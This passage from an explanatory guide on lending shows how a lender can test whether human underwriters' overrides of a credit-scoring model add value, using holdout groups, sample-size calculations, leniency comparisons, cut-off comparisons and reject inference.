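| Decline | Approve (low-side override) | 40 | 8 |
| Approve | Decline (high-side override) | 240 | Unknown |
| Decline | Decline | 160 | Unknown |

Only the 40 low-side overrides have known outcomes. Their default rate was 20 per cent and they lost the lender $24,000, so a manager might conclude that Team A should stop overriding the model.

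The third row comes from the holdout group, where the model approved 800 applicants and 56 defaulted. Team A also approved 22 of every 56 such defaulters, so the 240 applicants it declined that the model would have approved must have included about 34. Lending to those 240 would have lost $60,000. Together, the overrides gained the lender $36,000, or $16,000 after review costs, which is Team A's advantage over the model in the first table.

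A much worse team could also produce the same override table. If only 17 of the 240 would have defaulted, turning the 240 away would have cost the lender $42,000 in profit. The overrides would then have lost $66,000 in total, although the manager would see the same figures.

Totals can also hide which applicants benefit from overrides. In the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's 2003 publication, Dan Immergluck cites Deposit Guaranty, a lender found to have favoured non-minority applicants when it overrode its scores. Lenders should split the table by applicant group where the law allows them to hold that data.

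### How many loans the test needs

Chance alone will produce some difference between the two groups. To tell a default rate *p*₁ from a rate *p*₂, the number of loans needed in each group is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the common choices of 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power. With these, the test has a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when the true rates are the same, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of the stated size. Distinguishing a rate of 8 per cent from one of 6.5 per cent takes about 4,700 loans in each group.

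Suppose a lender refers 2,000 applications a month and puts 10 per cent of them in the holdout group, where the model approves 80 per cent. The holdout group then produces 160 loans a month. Because the underwriters' group is much larger, the holdout group needs only about 2,900 loans rather than 4,700, which would take 18 months instead of nearly two and a half years.

Differences in profit are much harder to detect than differences in default rates, because one default loses as much as nine good loans earn. Team A's advantage of $16 per application is worthwhile for a large lender, but confirming it would take about 90,000 applications in each group. Confirming a $50 advantage would take about 9,200. With 5,000 in each group, the lender could estimate the difference only to within about $47.

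The test needs fewer applications if an underwriter and the model both decide every case, and the lender randomly picks which decision to follow only when they disagree. When they agree, the outcome is the same whichever decision the lender follows, so those loans add only noise to the comparison. In Team A's case, this would cut the total from about 180,000 applications to about 80,000. This design wouldn't show whether waiting for a review makes applicants leave, since every applicant would have to wait for one.

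### Waiting for defaults

After the last loan in the test, the lender has to wait to see which borrowers default. If the 18-month test counts defaults within two years, the full result arrives three and a half years after the start, when the lender may already have replaced the model. This is a good reason to keep a small holdout group permanently and to record which version of the model made each decision. New results then arrive every month, although they always describe older loans.

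A lender can get results sooner by measuring early arrears, such as a payment 30 days late within the first six months. Early arrears are also more common than defaults, so the lender can detect a difference with fewer loans. But they can mislead, because some people with irregular incomes pay late at first but are good customers over time. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, studied a high-cost British lender that judged its loan examiners by a short-term default measure. The examiners treated immigrants and other applicants alike by that measure, but borderline immigrant applicants were worth £570 more each in long-run profit than borderline applicants born in Britain, which means the examiners had been turning away too many profitable immigrants.

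Early arrears can also miss problems, such as the bunching in the subprime car experiment.

Before relying on an early measure, a lender should use older loans to check that the measure predicts profit equally well for applicants approved by the model and those approved by underwriters. The lender can then use it to stop the test early if something goes wrong, for example if missed payments in the holdout group double. It should wait for the final results, on a date set in advance, to decide whether to keep review, because managers who check the figures every month and stop at the first significant difference will often mistake chance for a real effect.

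### Comparing lenient and strict underwriters

Lenders that can't run an experiment but already assign applications to underwriters at random or in strict rotation can learn from differences in underwriters' approval rates. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) is a practical guide to this method.

Suppose two underwriters each review 1,000 applicants. The lenient one approves 700, of whom 42 default, and the strict one approves 600, of whom 30 default. If the two groups of applicants were similar, the lenient underwriter's 100 extra loans account for the 12 extra defaults. The default rate on those extra loans is 12 per cent, which is above the break-even point of 10 per cent, so the strict underwriter was right to decline applicants like these.

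The lender can also use this method to compare a person with the model. It takes the 700 loans the lenient underwriter approved and removes the 100 with the highest risk scores from the model. If 18 of the 42 defaults are among those 100, the remaining 600 loans have 24 defaults, fewer than the strict underwriter's 30. Dobbie and colleagues used this kind of comparison at the British lender, which assigned first-time applicants to examiners in blind rotation. They estimate that a machine-learning rule aimed at long-run profit would have earned about 21 per cent more per applicant than the examiners did.

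All this assumes that underwriters affect repayment only by approving or declining, and that the lenient underwriter would approve everyone the strict one approves. The second assumption is hard to accept in a study of underwriters' skill because it implies that they are all equally skilled, as *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) explains, citing Chan, Gentzkow and Yu. If the lenient underwriter is also worse at spotting overstated incomes, the 12 extra defaults may come from anywhere among the 700 loans. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe a weaker version of the assumption, which has to hold only on average, and a way to test it.

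When many underwriters have decided only a few cases each, an underwriter's approval rate depends partly on the application under study, which brings back some of the bias the method is meant to remove. Researchers can correct this by calculating the rate without that application. Even then, the comparison provides no information about applicants whom every underwriter would decline.

### Comparing applicants on either side of a cut-off

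A lender that automatically approves applicants who score 700 or higher can use the regression discontinuity method on its own applicants. Unlike researchers who see only completed loans, it can compare profit per application just above and just below the cutoff.

The comparison assumes that nothing else, such as the interest rate, changes at 700, and that staff can't move applicants over the cut-off. Officers at the European consumer lender did that by re-entering applicants' data. A narrow range of scores makes the two groups more alike but leaves fewer loans to compare. The lender can use the result only to decide whether to move that cut-off slightly.

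### Inferring how declined applicants would have repaid

The cheapest option is reject inference, which in its simplest form assumes that declined applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones with the same recorded data. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), an exact answer also requires every kind of applicant to have had some chance of approval. If the underwriter saw information that isn't in the record, the data can give only a range of possible answers.

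Underwriters reviewing borderline applications usually see information the model doesn't have. Kozodoi and colleagues name manual overrides as one cause of the problem, because overrides make approval depend on that information. If an underwriter declines someone after an evasive phone call, for example, the model's record of that applicant doesn't reflect the call.

Researchers tested several ways of accounting for declined applicants in a credit model, using microloans in Spain where the lender had approved 1,967 applicants at random. About 66 per cent of these applicants fell at least three months behind, compared with 39 per cent of those the lender had accepted in the normal way. Treating every declined applicant as a defaulter produced the worst model. The researchers' own method, which labels only the declined applicants whose outcome seems clearest, produced the best. It modestly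 improved the chance that the model ranked a random good payer above a random defaulter, from 79.8 per cent when the model ignored declined applicants to 81.7 per cent.

Inference was more useful for forecasting a model's performance. Including declined applicants, with estimated outcomes, cut the typical error in the predicted default rate among approved applicants from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points. However, this lender's approvals were fully automated, and the methods are likely to do worse in a review band, where a person makes every decision.

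A more cautious lender can calculate a range for the default rate of declined applicants. Mansouri's method limits how much the odds of default can differ between applicants whose outcomes are known and those with the same recorded details whose outcomes are not. Suppose approved applicants of a certain type default 10 per cent of the time, and the lender accepts that the odds for declined ones could be up to twice as high or half as high. The default rate for the declined applicants is then between about 5 and 18 per cent. If the lender breaks even at 10 per cent, it can't tell whether the underwriters were right to decline them. The limit of two rests only on the lender's judgement, so choosing a smaller limit would narrow the range but not necessarily make it more accurate.

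### When to narrow, widen or end review

The average result for the whole band can hide parts where review works and parts where it doesn't. The lender should therefore look at each end separately:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Near the approve cut-off, the holdout group earns more than reviewed applications | Approve these applicants automatically |
| Near the decline cut-off, approved loans earn less than all the reviews cost | Decline these applicants automatically |
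| Review earns more than the automatic outcome at one end of the band | Refer a random share of applications just beyond that end, and widen the band if review pays there too |
| Review earns less than the best automatic rule in every part of the band | End it for decisions about risk |
| The range of likely results includes both a worthwhile gain and a loss | Continue the test, or keep review only where there is other evidence for it |

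For applications that would otherwise be declined automatically, the lender needs no holdout group, because an automatic decline earns nothing. Suppose 100 reviews cost $2,000 and lead to 30 loans. If 2 of the loans default, the loans earn $6,000, leaving the lender $4,000 after paying for the reviews. If 3 default, the loans earn nothing and the lender loses the $2,000.

If a lender divides its results by score, loan size, type of income and underwriter, some groups will look good or bad by chance. It should treat these findings as tentative and check them on new applications before it changes the referral band.

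Skilled underwriters can still produce a poor result. If they catch most defaulters but also turn away a third of good payers, the lender should first find out why. They may be declining everyone whose documents arrive late, or protecting a bonus that depends only on defaults. Correcting the cause and repeating the test may be better than ending review.

A lender that ends routine review of borderline applications must still offer any review the law requires and have someone resolve conflicting data. It can also keep sending a small random share of borderline applications to underwriters. If a recession or a new kind of applicant makes the model less reliable, the lender may learn from that group's results that review has become worthwhile again.
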